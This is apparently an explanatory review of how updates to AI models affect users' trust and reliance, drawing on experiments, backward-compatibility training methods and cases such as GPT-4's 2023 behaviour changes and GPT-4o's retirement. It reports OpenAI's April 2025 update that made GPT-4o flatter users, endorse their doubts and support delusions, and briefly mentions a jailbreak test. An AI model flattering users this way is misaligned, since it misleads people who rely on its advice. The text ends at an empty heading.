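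Other research looks at the order in which people see a system succeed and fail. In *Second chance for a first impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) tracked trust over repeated interactions and concluded that first impressions and improvements in accuracy both affect how it develops. If first impressions last, two doctors who see the same predictions from an updated model may trust it differently because one of them started on an earlier version.

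Expertise matters because an error can only lower trust if the user recognises it. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, therefore studied the order of errors together with users' knowledge of the subject. The assembly-line game cannot show how differences in expertise affect trust, because everyone learned about every error they accepted.

Trust can also carry over from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The assistant had a different fixed accuracy for each task. When people's estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task was 10 percentage points higher, their starting estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Similarly, an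 update that damages one function of a system might make users less willing to rely on functions it did not change. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not include an update.

### Does trust survive an update that makes a system worse?

People who trust a system less when it gets worse have some protection against a bad update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study of how to show people changes in an AI agent's behaviour, repeats a claim that people often don't lower their trust in this way. It attributes the finding to "Effect of model updates on user trust in AI systems" by Yifan Zhang and colleagues, which it lists as pages 379 to 390 of the 2020 Intelligent User Interfaces conference proceedings.

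Those pages contain other papers. The dblp bibliography lists one on driver drowsiness that ends on page 379, one on time-series charts that runs from 380 to 389, and one on office assistants that starts on 390. At the very least, the reference has the wrong details. The claim may still be true, but readers should not rely on it unless someone can produce the original study.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) compared people who saw a system's accuracy rise, fall or stay the same. Trust, measured by agreement with statements such as "the system performs reliably", did not differ significantly between the three groups, though the experiment may have missed a real difference. People who had given the system corrections trusted it less than people who had not. Among those who gave corrections, people who saw accuracy rise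 were more likely than people who saw no change to agree that the system was using their input correctly. Those who saw accuracy fall did not differ significantly from either group.

Even a clear result on trust would not show how people act. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that changing a model's explanations could affect how much people said they trusted it without affecting their tendency to adopt its recommendations. The assembly-line game avoids this problem by scoring decisions.

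### Why long experience could slow people down

Biswas and colleagues also measured how fast people revise their beliefs. In each of ten trials per task, participants decided whether to use the assistant's answer, found out whether it was right, and then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right in future. These estimates strongly predicted whether participants used the assistant, so reliance could be slow to change if beliefs are.

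The researchers compared these estimates with a formula for how a perfectly rational person would learn. Let *p*₀ be the accuracy the person expects at the start, and let *S* be the strength of that expectation, expressed as the number of past results it is worth. After *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, the person should expect an accuracy of

(*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

For example, someone might expect the assistant to be right 80% of the time and hold that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten results. After one wrong answer, their estimate should fall to 8/11, or 73%, under the formula. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which in this example would leave them at about 76%.

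In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that this average combines two kinds of response. People left their estimate unchanged 67.3% of the time. When they did change it, they moved it nearly as far as the formula prescribes, though looking only at those trials makes people seem more responsive than they are. A change was more likely when the result was further from what the person expected. The researchers warn that an unchanged estimate does not prove that someone has learned nothing, because the person may have rounded the number or thought the shift too small to report.

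The formula also suggests why findings from short experiments may not carry over to people who have used a system for years. The participants had ten trials per task, and the workers in the assembly-line game had about 75 objects before the update. A doctor who has seen 500 predictions has a much larger *S*. If she expects 80% accuracy and the system then fails ten times in a row, her estimate under the formula falls only to 78%, whereas it would fall to 40% with an *S* of 10. Such a small change makes sense if the system is the same, but if a developer has replaced it, most of her 500 results are about a model she no longer uses.

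She would probably become suspicious well before the tenth failure, because a system that is right 80% of the time would fail ten times in a row only about once in 10 million attempts. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that accuracy never changes, as was true in the experiment. But updates rarely cause such obvious failures. Suppose an update lowers accuracy on elderly patients from 95% to 85%. Among the next 20 elderly patients, she would see about three errors instead of one, assuming she finds out about all of them. Even the old model would make three or more errors in about 8% of such groups, so she could reasonably attribute them to chance. If she knew that the model had changed, the same three errors would give her much more reason to start checking its predictions for elderly patients.

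## Have updates disrupted the users of deployed systems?

Companies regularly replace or retrain AI systems that people are already using, sometimes without announcing it. The stakes are higher in these field cases than in the assembly-line game, because users' own work and sometimes their health are at risk. But the evidence consists mostly of company statements, complaints and tests of the models themselves. It seldom shows which outputs people followed or whether those outputs were right. Complaints are especially hard to interpret, because someone can miss an old product and still judge the new one's outputs accurately.

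### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

By mid-2023 many enthusiasts believed that GPT-4, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, had got worse since its release that March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also answered only 22.1% of opinion-survey questions in June, compared with 97.6% in March. The share of its programs that ran without editing and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

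In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these tests had detected a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheaper. The first version of the study had used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite. Neither version seemed to do the divisions needed to check.

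Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in their revised version, which produced the figures above, and still found a large drop. But these composites were easier to identify than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which had no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in 5 or an even digit. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 may not have worked that way, but its score doesn't prove that it could test for primes.

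The result for computer programs can also be explained without a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues had asked for code only, but the June version added formatting marks that stopped the programs from running. With the extra text removed, 70% of its programs passed the tests, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following that instruction. Someone reading the code in a chat window might not have minded, but the code would have failed for a company that fed it straight into other software.

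A change in behaviour can still make people's reliance inappropriate. Suppose a user had learned in March to accept the answer "composite" and check the answer "prime". By June GPT-4 was answering "composite" for almost every number, so the user would have been accepting answers that were little better than guesses.

The medical results show that an update can disrupt users more than the change in accuracy suggests. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions therefore went from right to wrong, which gives a compatibility score of 91% to 95%. A student who no longer checked GPT-4's answers could have been misled on questions that it used to get right.

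Chen and colleagues tested models, not people, so it is unknown whether any student was misled. The complaints don't settle it either. The software developer Willison (2023) thought that people were probably noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He was more troubled by the lack of release notes, which made it hard to build dependable software on a platform that kept changing. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that in July of that year OpenAI acknowledged GPT-4 might have got worse at some tasks, even though most measures had improved. Without a dated list of changes, users could not check whether their impression of a decline coincided with an update.

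### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

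OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came to be released. The company had begun to reward the model for responses that earned a thumbs-up from users. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

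OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and the release notes contained too little information about it. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The users who liked the new version were not necessarily relying on it well. Sycophancy is hard to detect because people have no reason to check a wrong answer that agrees with what they already think. Even the measure of appropriate reliance that Schemmer and colleagues proposed can miss it. Suppose a user starts out wrong on 20 questions. The old version answers all 20 correctly and the user switches to its answer on 15, leaving 5 errors. After an update, the model agrees with the user's mistake on 12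 questions and corrects it on the other 8. If the user still accepts three quarters of the corrections, they switch on 6 questions and finish with 14 errors. Relative AI reliance is 0.75 both times because the measure leaves out cases in which the user and the system agree.

Nobody has published such figures for the April update. OpenAI's trial recorded ratings, preferences and usage, none of which shows whether people followed bad advice. The reports of harmful replies make misplaced reliance plausible, but they don't establish how often it happened. OpenAI later promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

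### The removal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace all the others so that users would not have to pick a model for each task. Many users objected, including one who wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning" (Fortune, 2025). Others had built their workflows around a particular model. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*).

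By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model that users wanted back, without changing its name. Users may have adjusted to these changes without much trouble or not noticed them. Either way, their attachment to GPT-4o does not show that its behaviour had been constant.

GPT-5's automatic switcher, which decided which model in ChatGPT should handle each question, caused a less emotional problem that is more relevant to appropriate reliance. According to an announcement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the switcher was not working for part of the launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". People who tried it then may have formed a lasting impression from a system that was not working as OpenAI intended. Even a working switcher makes it harder to learn where the system fails, because two similar questions may go to different models.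 OpenAI said it would show more clearly which model was answering, but it did not report whether people had relied on GPT-5 too much or too little.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That could be hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The company said it had used their feedback to make newer models warmer and to let users adjust the tone. These changes address what people missed about GPT-4o, but users can't learn from them which questions GPT-4o got right and the newer models get wrong.

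The pattern continued in late November 2026, when Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that OpenAI was replacing that model with GPT-6.2, which fans of GPT-5.6 considered inferior. Users may be right that a replacement is worse for their purposes, but their preference for the old model doesn't measure how well either model performs.

### People who depend on a chatbot for support

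The loss can be greater for people who use a chatbot as a companion or in place of therapy. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. Eight also kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a final interview. Many participants had turned to chatbots because therapy was too expensive or hard to get, or because they did not want to burden their friends.

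A man who had spent months building a romantic companion on ChatGPT told researchers that OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o had "lobotomized" her. He said he used to talk to her freely, but now she would tell him that they could not discuss certain things. When he tried to recreate her on another company's system, the result was like a photocopy of a photocopy. Vecchione and colleagues argue that users in this position have no say in updates and no record of what has changed.

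His distress was real, but it is not evidence that he relied on the new version inappropriately. He noticed that it behaved differently and did not mistake it for the companion he had known. Someone who was content with the update could still rely on it inappropriately, for example by following the new version's bad advice about medication because the old version's advice had been good.

The participants' comments about flattery are more relevant to misplaced reliance. Several called their chatbot a "yes-man", and many had written instructions telling it not to flatter them. One said that it would validate her whatever she said, and that she needed to avoid getting caught up in that. These participants had some idea of where the system failed, but they still had to make an effort to resist its flattery. If an update makes a chatbot more flattering, users who already know about the fault may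 be better prepared than new users, but the study cannot test this because it had only 18 participants, all of them already regular users.

Distress and reliance also need different remedies. Keeping an old model available for a few more months gives people time to say goodbye or move their work. But if the old model was sycophantic, they may keep following its bad advice during those months.

### Notice periods and pinned versions

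Developers who build products on OpenAI's models usually get more warning than people who use ChatGPT. They reach the models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI says that it notifies affected API customers by email and in its documentation, and that a model it has marked for retirement keeps working until its shutdown date. Some recent cases show the difference in notice:

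| Model | Service | Announced | End date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 3 months |
| gpt-image-1-mini | API | 2 June 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 6 months |
| gpt-realtime | API | 20 July 2026 | 20 January 2027 | 6 months |

Business and education customers also had extra time with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, where they could keep using it until 3 April 2026 inside custom GPTs. These are versions of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that after a retirement, custom GPTs move automatically to the closest newer model. A teacher who set one up for a class might find that it still has the same name and instructions but makes different mistakes.

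Developers can delay such a change by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated one, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, instead of a general name that OpenAI can later point to a newer model. They can then test the new version on their own cases before switching, and warn their users about any differences. Pinning also made the 2023 comparison possible, because Chen and colleagues could still use both the March and June versions.

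Pinning a model to one version removes a large source of variation in its answers, but not all of it. When Chen and colleagues ran their opinion survey twice on the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed.

Pinning also does not cover everything around the model. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour with an emergency edit to the system prompt before it had restored the old model. The developer of a medical or legal assistant could likewise pin the model and then change the assistant's instructions or the documents it consults. The assistant's users do not control the pin and may not know which version they are using.

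Pinning a model version also preserves its faults. Chen and colleagues tried a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safety rules, on 100 questions that GPT-4 was not supposed to answer. The March version answered 78% of them directly, and the June version only 31%. A developer who stayed with the March version for consistency would have kept the weaker defence. A pinned model can also become less accurate if there are changes in the patients or customers it is used for.

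The protection is temporary. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists shutdowns of GPT-5 and o3 in those two weeks, about 16 months after GPT-5's release. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, models that customers have fine-tuned on their own data also stop working when OpenAI retires the base model. A developer who has skipped several versions by the shutdown may face more changes at once than one who updated each time. But the date is known in advance, so the developer can prepare users for the switch.

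### Cars that receive new software

A driver has much less time than a ChatGPT user to work out that a system has changed. In *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017), the human factors researcher Mica Endsley recorded her own six months of driving a Tesla Model S. Tesla updates the car's software over the air, so its driving features can change after purchase. Endsley reported problems with training, with forming a mental model of the automation and with confusion between its modes. Sarter and Woods had found much the same difficulties among airline pilots, even though pilots, unlike most car owners, receive formal training.

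Her diary helps identify what can go wrong, but it covers one driver, an automation expert who was looking for problems, so it cannot show how often ordinary drivers misjudge a car after an update. It also cannot easily separate the effect of new software from the effect of practice, since she was learning about the car throughout. A stronger study would follow many drivers through the same update and compare how often they took over when the car needed help and how often they took over unnecessarily.

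### One medical system, several versions

In medicine, copies of one system can become different when hospitals update them separately. In 2023, Hatherley and Robert Sparrow distinguished this variation between copies from a system's change over time. Hatherley explains that the copies can differ even if two hospitals retrain them on the same data, because the order of the training examples can affect the result. If the developer instead sends one updated model to every hospital, the system changes over time, but every hospital has the same version.

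Local retraining may be good for patients, since a hospital that treats many elderly people might get a model that suits them better. But a doctor who works at two hospitals that have each retrained the software needs two mental models for what looks like one product, and has to remember which applies. Advice from colleagues also becomes less dependable, because a warning that the software misses a certain kind of fracture may be correct at one hospital and wrong at the other.

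When two versions of a model disagree, the doctor cannot assume the latest is right. Hatherley points out that additional training data sometimes reduces a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it already served worst. One version may also be more reliable across the whole population while the other is more reliable for patients with a particular disease, so the doctor would need results for patients similar to the one being treated.

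Hatherley's hospital cases are hypothetical. He warns that an update could put patients at risk until doctors have adjusted, but his evidence for such an adjustment period is the assembly-line experiment by Bansal and colleagues. A hospital could look for this period directly by measuring its doctors' relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance before and after an update. If it also took these measurements at a second site that had not yet updated, it could check whether any change was due to the update or to something else, such as a change in the patients.

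## Can an update be built so that it does not break what users have learned?

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* applies the idea to models that advise people. A locally compatible update stays correct in the cases where the old version was correct and a particular user trusted it. A globally compatible update stays correct in every case where the old version was correct, so it is safe for every user and the developer doesn't have to find out what each of them believes.

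Few real updates are globally compatible, so the researchers measure how close an update comes with the compatibility score:

*C* = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

In the worst-case example from the assembly-line game, *C* was about 0.81. No update from 80% to 85% accuracy could score lower, because all 15 of the new model's errors fell on cases that the old one got right. If the new errors had been unrelated to the old ones, the new model would have been right on 85% of the cases the old model got right, for a *C* of 0.85. A developer could therefore expect that seemingly high score here without trying to preserve the old model's successes.

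Other researchers count negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as negative flips divided by all cases, which is 15% in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the same name but divides by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 15/80, or 19%. Published rates are therefore not always comparable. Yan and colleagues also calculate a relative rate, which divides their negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. In the example it is 15% / (80% × 15%), or 125%.

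Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, add a second score, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. This is useful when the new model is very accurate. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and all the remaining errors are new. The compatibility score is 89/90, or almost 99%, but the second score is zero. A user who still checks only the cases the old model got wrong will miss every error.

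### Where new errors come from

Retraining can introduce new errors even when the data stay the same, because training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. Srivastava and colleagues trained 25 pairs of simple credit-risk models, using identical data within each pair. The models were right about 70.5% of the time. On average, the second model was right on 94.5% of the cases the first had got right (its compatibility score), so about 4% of all cases went from right to wrong. The models were unsure about many of these cases but confident about some, and users are especially likely to accept a confident prediction.

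New training data can concentrate a model's errors in one kind of input. Developers often start with a small, carefully checked dataset and later add a larger one from the web, which may contain more mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues simulated this by mislabelling some of the comedy reviews used to train a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When they mislabelled between 40% and 47% of the comedy reviews, the updated model became more accurate on both positive and negative reviews, but less accurate on comedies. A developer who tracked accuracy only for positive and negative reviews would have missed the problem. Checking the negative flips would have revealed it, because 59.5% of them were comedies when 47% of the comedy reviews were mislabelled, compared with 20% when the labels were correct.

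They also simulated a program that reads company names on receipts. A finance team compares its output with a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle" spelled with zeros. The list depends on what the program can read, much as a user's habits depend on what a model gets right. The researchers retrained the program on five times as much data, with some labels swapped between characters that look alike. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, with a compatibility score of 89%, but its accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. It also became much worse at reading the capital letter Z, whose labels they had not swapped.

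From these figures the researchers calculated that the chance of misreading at least one character in "G00gle" rose from 85% to 99%. The old program already misread that name most of the time, so the update could do little further harm. For "Nlke", with a lowercase L in place of the i, the chance rose from 55% to 86%, an increase that would matter more to the finance team.

### Penalising new errors

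Developers usually train a model by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. For a yes-or-no prediction, a common choice is *L* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the true answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.3 gives a loss of about 1.20. The formula does not include the old model's predictions, so training does not specifically preserve the ones that were correct.

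Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed adding a second term, which they call dissonance:

*L*c = *L* + *λ* × *I* × *L*

Here *I* is 1 if the old model got the case right and 0 if it did not. The developer chooses the weight *λ*. With *λ* = 1 and *p* = 0.3, the penalty doubles from about 1.20 to 2.41 if the old model was right, but stays at 1.20 if the old model was wrong too.

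Suppose the old model got one case right and another wrong, and there are two candidates to replace it. Model A gives the true answer a probability of 0.3 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, and model B gives it 0.9 and 0.3. Their ordinary losses are equal, at about 1.31. With *λ* = 1, model A's loss is 2.51 and model B's is 1.41, so training favours model B, which does better on the case the old model got right.

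The researchers also tried two penalties based on imitation. One penalises the new model for departing from the old model's probabilities in every case. If the old model gave the true answer a probability of only 0.2, this penalty is smallest when the new model does the same, so the new model learns to repeat the mistake. The other, called strict imitation, applies only where the old model was right. The new model then doesn't learn the old model's errors, but it still learns to match the old model's low confidence. If the old model was right with a probability of 0.6, the new model is penalised more for giving the true answer 0.95 than for giving it 0.6.

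Ordinary retraining had given low scores on the data about reoffending, loans and hospital deaths. The table below breaks these scores down by type of model. The researchers used logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and a small neural network. They measured performance with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (such as a patient who died) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

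| Prediction | Type of model | AUC before | AUC after | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Loan default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Loan default | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

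Every model improved on average but got many cases wrong that it had previously got right. AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, so some of these new errors may come from the cutoff used to turn each model's scores into a yes or no.

Adding dissonance made the updates more compatible. As the researchers raised *λ* for logistic regression, compatibility at first improved with little loss of AUC, but further increases reduced AUC more. The penalty on new errors worked better than either form of imitation on all three datasets. The researchers attribute this to imitation's reliance on the old models' probabilities being worth copying, when those models had learned from only 200 examples. Microsoft's page for *Updates in Human-AI Teams* offers developers a free software library with loss functions of this kind and charts for comparing two versions.

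The penalty cannot fully make up for bad data. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on an image classifier whose new training data included cars labelled as trucks and vice versa. Compatibility and overall accuracy both improved, but accuracy on cars and trucks often stayed below the overall figure and did not reach the level the new model achieved with clean labels.

### When copying the old model works better

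Yan and colleagues reached a different conclusion about imitation. They worked with large image classifiers and included the penalty on new errors as a simple method to beat. Their own method, focal distillation, trains the new model to match the old one's raw outputs on every image, but with six times the weight on images that the old model got right. The table gives the new model's error rate, followed by its negative flip rate:

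| Update | Ordinary retraining | Penalty on new errors | Focal distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, ImageNet photographs | 30.3% / 6.4% | 29.3% / 5.7% | 30.5% / 2.4% |
| Same network, iNaturalist wildlife photographs | 41.1% / 7.8% | 45.5% / 11.1% | 41.8% / 2.7% |
| Larger network, ImageNet | 25.9% / 4.9% | 24.4% / 3.8% | 26.5% / 2.9% |
| Larger network and more data, ImageNet | 23.8% / 3.6% | 23.3% / 3.1% | 27.9% / 2.4% |

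When the old and new networks were the same size, focal distillation removed well over half of the negative flips and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The penalty on new errors helped slightly on ImageNet but made results worse on iNaturalist. Yan and colleagues say it is hard to give enough weight to the examples the old network got right without making the new network memorise them.

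Copying only the old model's successes, which resembles strict imitation, also fell short, with a flip rate of 5.3% on ImageNet. Copying all of the old model's behaviour with equal weight, including its mistakes, lowered the rate to 3.9%. The researchers' explanation is that the new network has to be trained on the old one's behaviour on all the images before it can reproduce that behaviour on new ones.

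The results differ from those of Bansal and colleagues probably because the old models differed in quality. A new network can benefit from copying an old one trained on the same images, but a model trained on 5,000 examples has little to gain from copying one trained on 200. The last row of the table fits this explanation. When the new network was larger and had more data, focal distillation reduced negative flips by about one percentage point but lowered accuracy by about four. The penalty on new errors did better than ordinary retraining on both accuracy and negative flips.

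Yan and colleagues got the fewest flips when they averaged 16 networks for the old version and another 16 for the new one. Averaging cancels out some of the random variation between training runs, and the flip rate fell to 1.7% even though the two groups shared only their training data. But running 16 networks takes far more computation than running one, and the developer needs to have used a group for the old version too.

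A developer can also set a limit on flips and look for the best update within it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses such a limit when teaching a model to decline image questions it cannot answer. The updated model can only give its original answer or decline, so every negative flip is a refusal. Users can see a refusal and look for the answer elsewhere, but they may not be able to tell a new wrong answer from a right one.

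### Updating language models

Companies often adapt a general language model to a particular task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the developer releases a new version of the model, the company has to train the adapter again. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found that this update can change many answers even when average accuracy stays the same. When they moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two versions of Meta's language model, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding went from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong.

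Their method trains a second adapter for the new model, called a compatibility adapter, in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary adapter for the new model and use it as the starting point for the compatibility adapter.
2. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, check whether the model with the compatibility adapter predicts it correctly.
3. If it does, train the adapter towards the ordinary new model's probabilities. If it does not, train it towards the old model's.

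Training therefore uses the old model's guidance only where the new model makes mistakes. On a test of everyday reasoning, this reduced negative flips by 34%, compared with 20% when the researchers used the guidance wherever the old model was right.

On the language-understanding test, the method reduced the flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Part of the reduction came from the model making fewer errors overall, not from staying close to the old model. By Yan and colleagues' relative measure, flips fell from 52% to 41% of the number expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. That is about half the proportional improvement in the raw flip rate. Users benefit both from fewer errors and from closer agreement with the old model.

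The method worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. In an update between two versions of Microsoft's much smaller Phi model, the flip rate on the same test rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. In another update, the old version had solved only 3.4% of the problems on a school mathematics test. There the method lowered the new version's score from 30% to 27% and prevented almost no flips. The method also does not work when the model's vocabulary changes, as it did between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

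Echterhoff and colleagues argue that developers should also try to keep a model's mistakes consistent if they cannot correct them. Suppose an assistant always writes dates with the month before the day, and its user has learned to swap them. If an update makes it put the year in the wrong place instead, the user's habit no longer helps. The compatibility score does not count such cases because the old answer was already wrong.

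Free text is harder to score, since one summary can be slightly better or worse than another. After the Llama update, 49% of conversation summaries overlapped less with a human-written summary than before, although the average overlap barely changed. The compatibility adapter reduced that share to 41%. But the measure counts even tiny differences, so readers might not have noticed many of these changes.

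Going back to an old version can also disrupt users. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares versions of six families of language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old version's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer version's. Companies sometimes go back to an older model because it has become cheaper, and users who have learned the newer version may then face more disruption than the original update caused.

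Changes to parts of a system other than its language model can have the same effect. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures negative flips when a developer replaces the retriever, the component that finds documents relevant to a query. Compatibility testing therefore has to cover the whole system, not just the language model.

If developers could tell which answers were likely to flip, they could warn users about those answers or keep using the old model for them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* examines signals that are available when a model answers and finds no universal predictor among them. Yan and colleagues had a similar problem with images. Those whose answers flipped tended to have high uncertainty, but many other images were just as uncertain.

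### Compatible for whom?

An update can have a high compatibility score and still make a system seriously worse for one user. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who specialises in moles on the face and uses a program that detects skin cancer. An update raises the program's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on faces to 60%.

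Suppose the old program was right about 700 of 1,000 moles, including 80 of the 100 on the face. If the update gets 20 of those 80 wrong but still gets the other 620 right, its overall score is 680/700, or 97%. For this doctor, only the facial moles count, so the score is 60/80, or 75%.

Martinez and colleagues tried making a separate update for each user. Their method gives extra weight to cases from the user's own history, including those the old model got right. It tries several combinations of weights and keeps the one that gives that user the best balance of accuracy and compatibility on cases set aside for comparison.

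The researchers tested it on two sets of data from online learning, in which the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. They report average improvements of 22.7% and 21.3% over the unpersonalised method, but a few large gains account for much of this. One student's result improved by 307%, while the median improvement was about 10% in the first dataset and 4% in the second. Personalisation made the result worse for three of the ten students in each dataset. The students in both datasets were the subjects of the model's predictions and were not deciding whether to follow its advice.

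The method assumes that users will keep seeing the same kinds of cases. If the doctor moves to a general skin clinic, an update that favours facial moles could serve her badly. Giving each doctor a different model could also result in two doctors getting conflicting advice about the same patient, a problem Hatherley describes for hospitals that update separately.

### When the right answer is unknown or has changed

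To calculate a compatibility score, a developer must know which answers were right, and in some fields that is hard to establish. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has no single definitive test, and experienced doctors can disagree about whether a patient has it. If the recorded diagnosis is wrong, and the old model matched it but the new model gives the correct diagnosis, the developer will count the correction as a negative flip. The penalty on new errors makes this worse, because it gives extra weight to reproducing false diagnoses that the old model matched.

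The old model may also have influenced the records. If doctors tended to accept its diagnoses, the records will match those diagnoses more often than they should, and a new model that gives different ones will look less compatible than it is. A hospital could reduce the problem by having specialists diagnose a sample of patients without seeing either model's output, although this would take time and some disagreements would remain.

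A correct answer can become outdated. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the test cases may no longer resemble those that users meet, and that users' expectations may change. A developer who wants to preserve users' good habits should therefore test an update on recent cases and leave out any for which the old model's answer is no longer right. Srivastava and colleagues add that when the stakes are low, a developer may reasonably give up some compatibility for accuracy.

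Copying an old model can also preserve its biases. Echterhoff and colleagues name this as a risk of their method but did not test for it. An updated model can also score well on ordinary inputs and still be less resistant to attack than the old one. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), an update can cause negative flips in robustness as well as in accuracy. For example, the old model might have classified an image correctly even after an attacker altered it, while the new one classifies the original correctly but gets the altered version wrong.

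Small losses can also add up over several updates. If each of ten updates scores 97%, with its losses spread evenly across the cases the previous version got right, and no lost case comes back, the tenth update will be right on only about 74% of the cases the original version got right. Someone who uses the system every day might adjust along the way, but someone who learned the original version and came back after the tenth update would find it very different, even though every update had passed the same test.

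### Do higher scores lead to better decisions?

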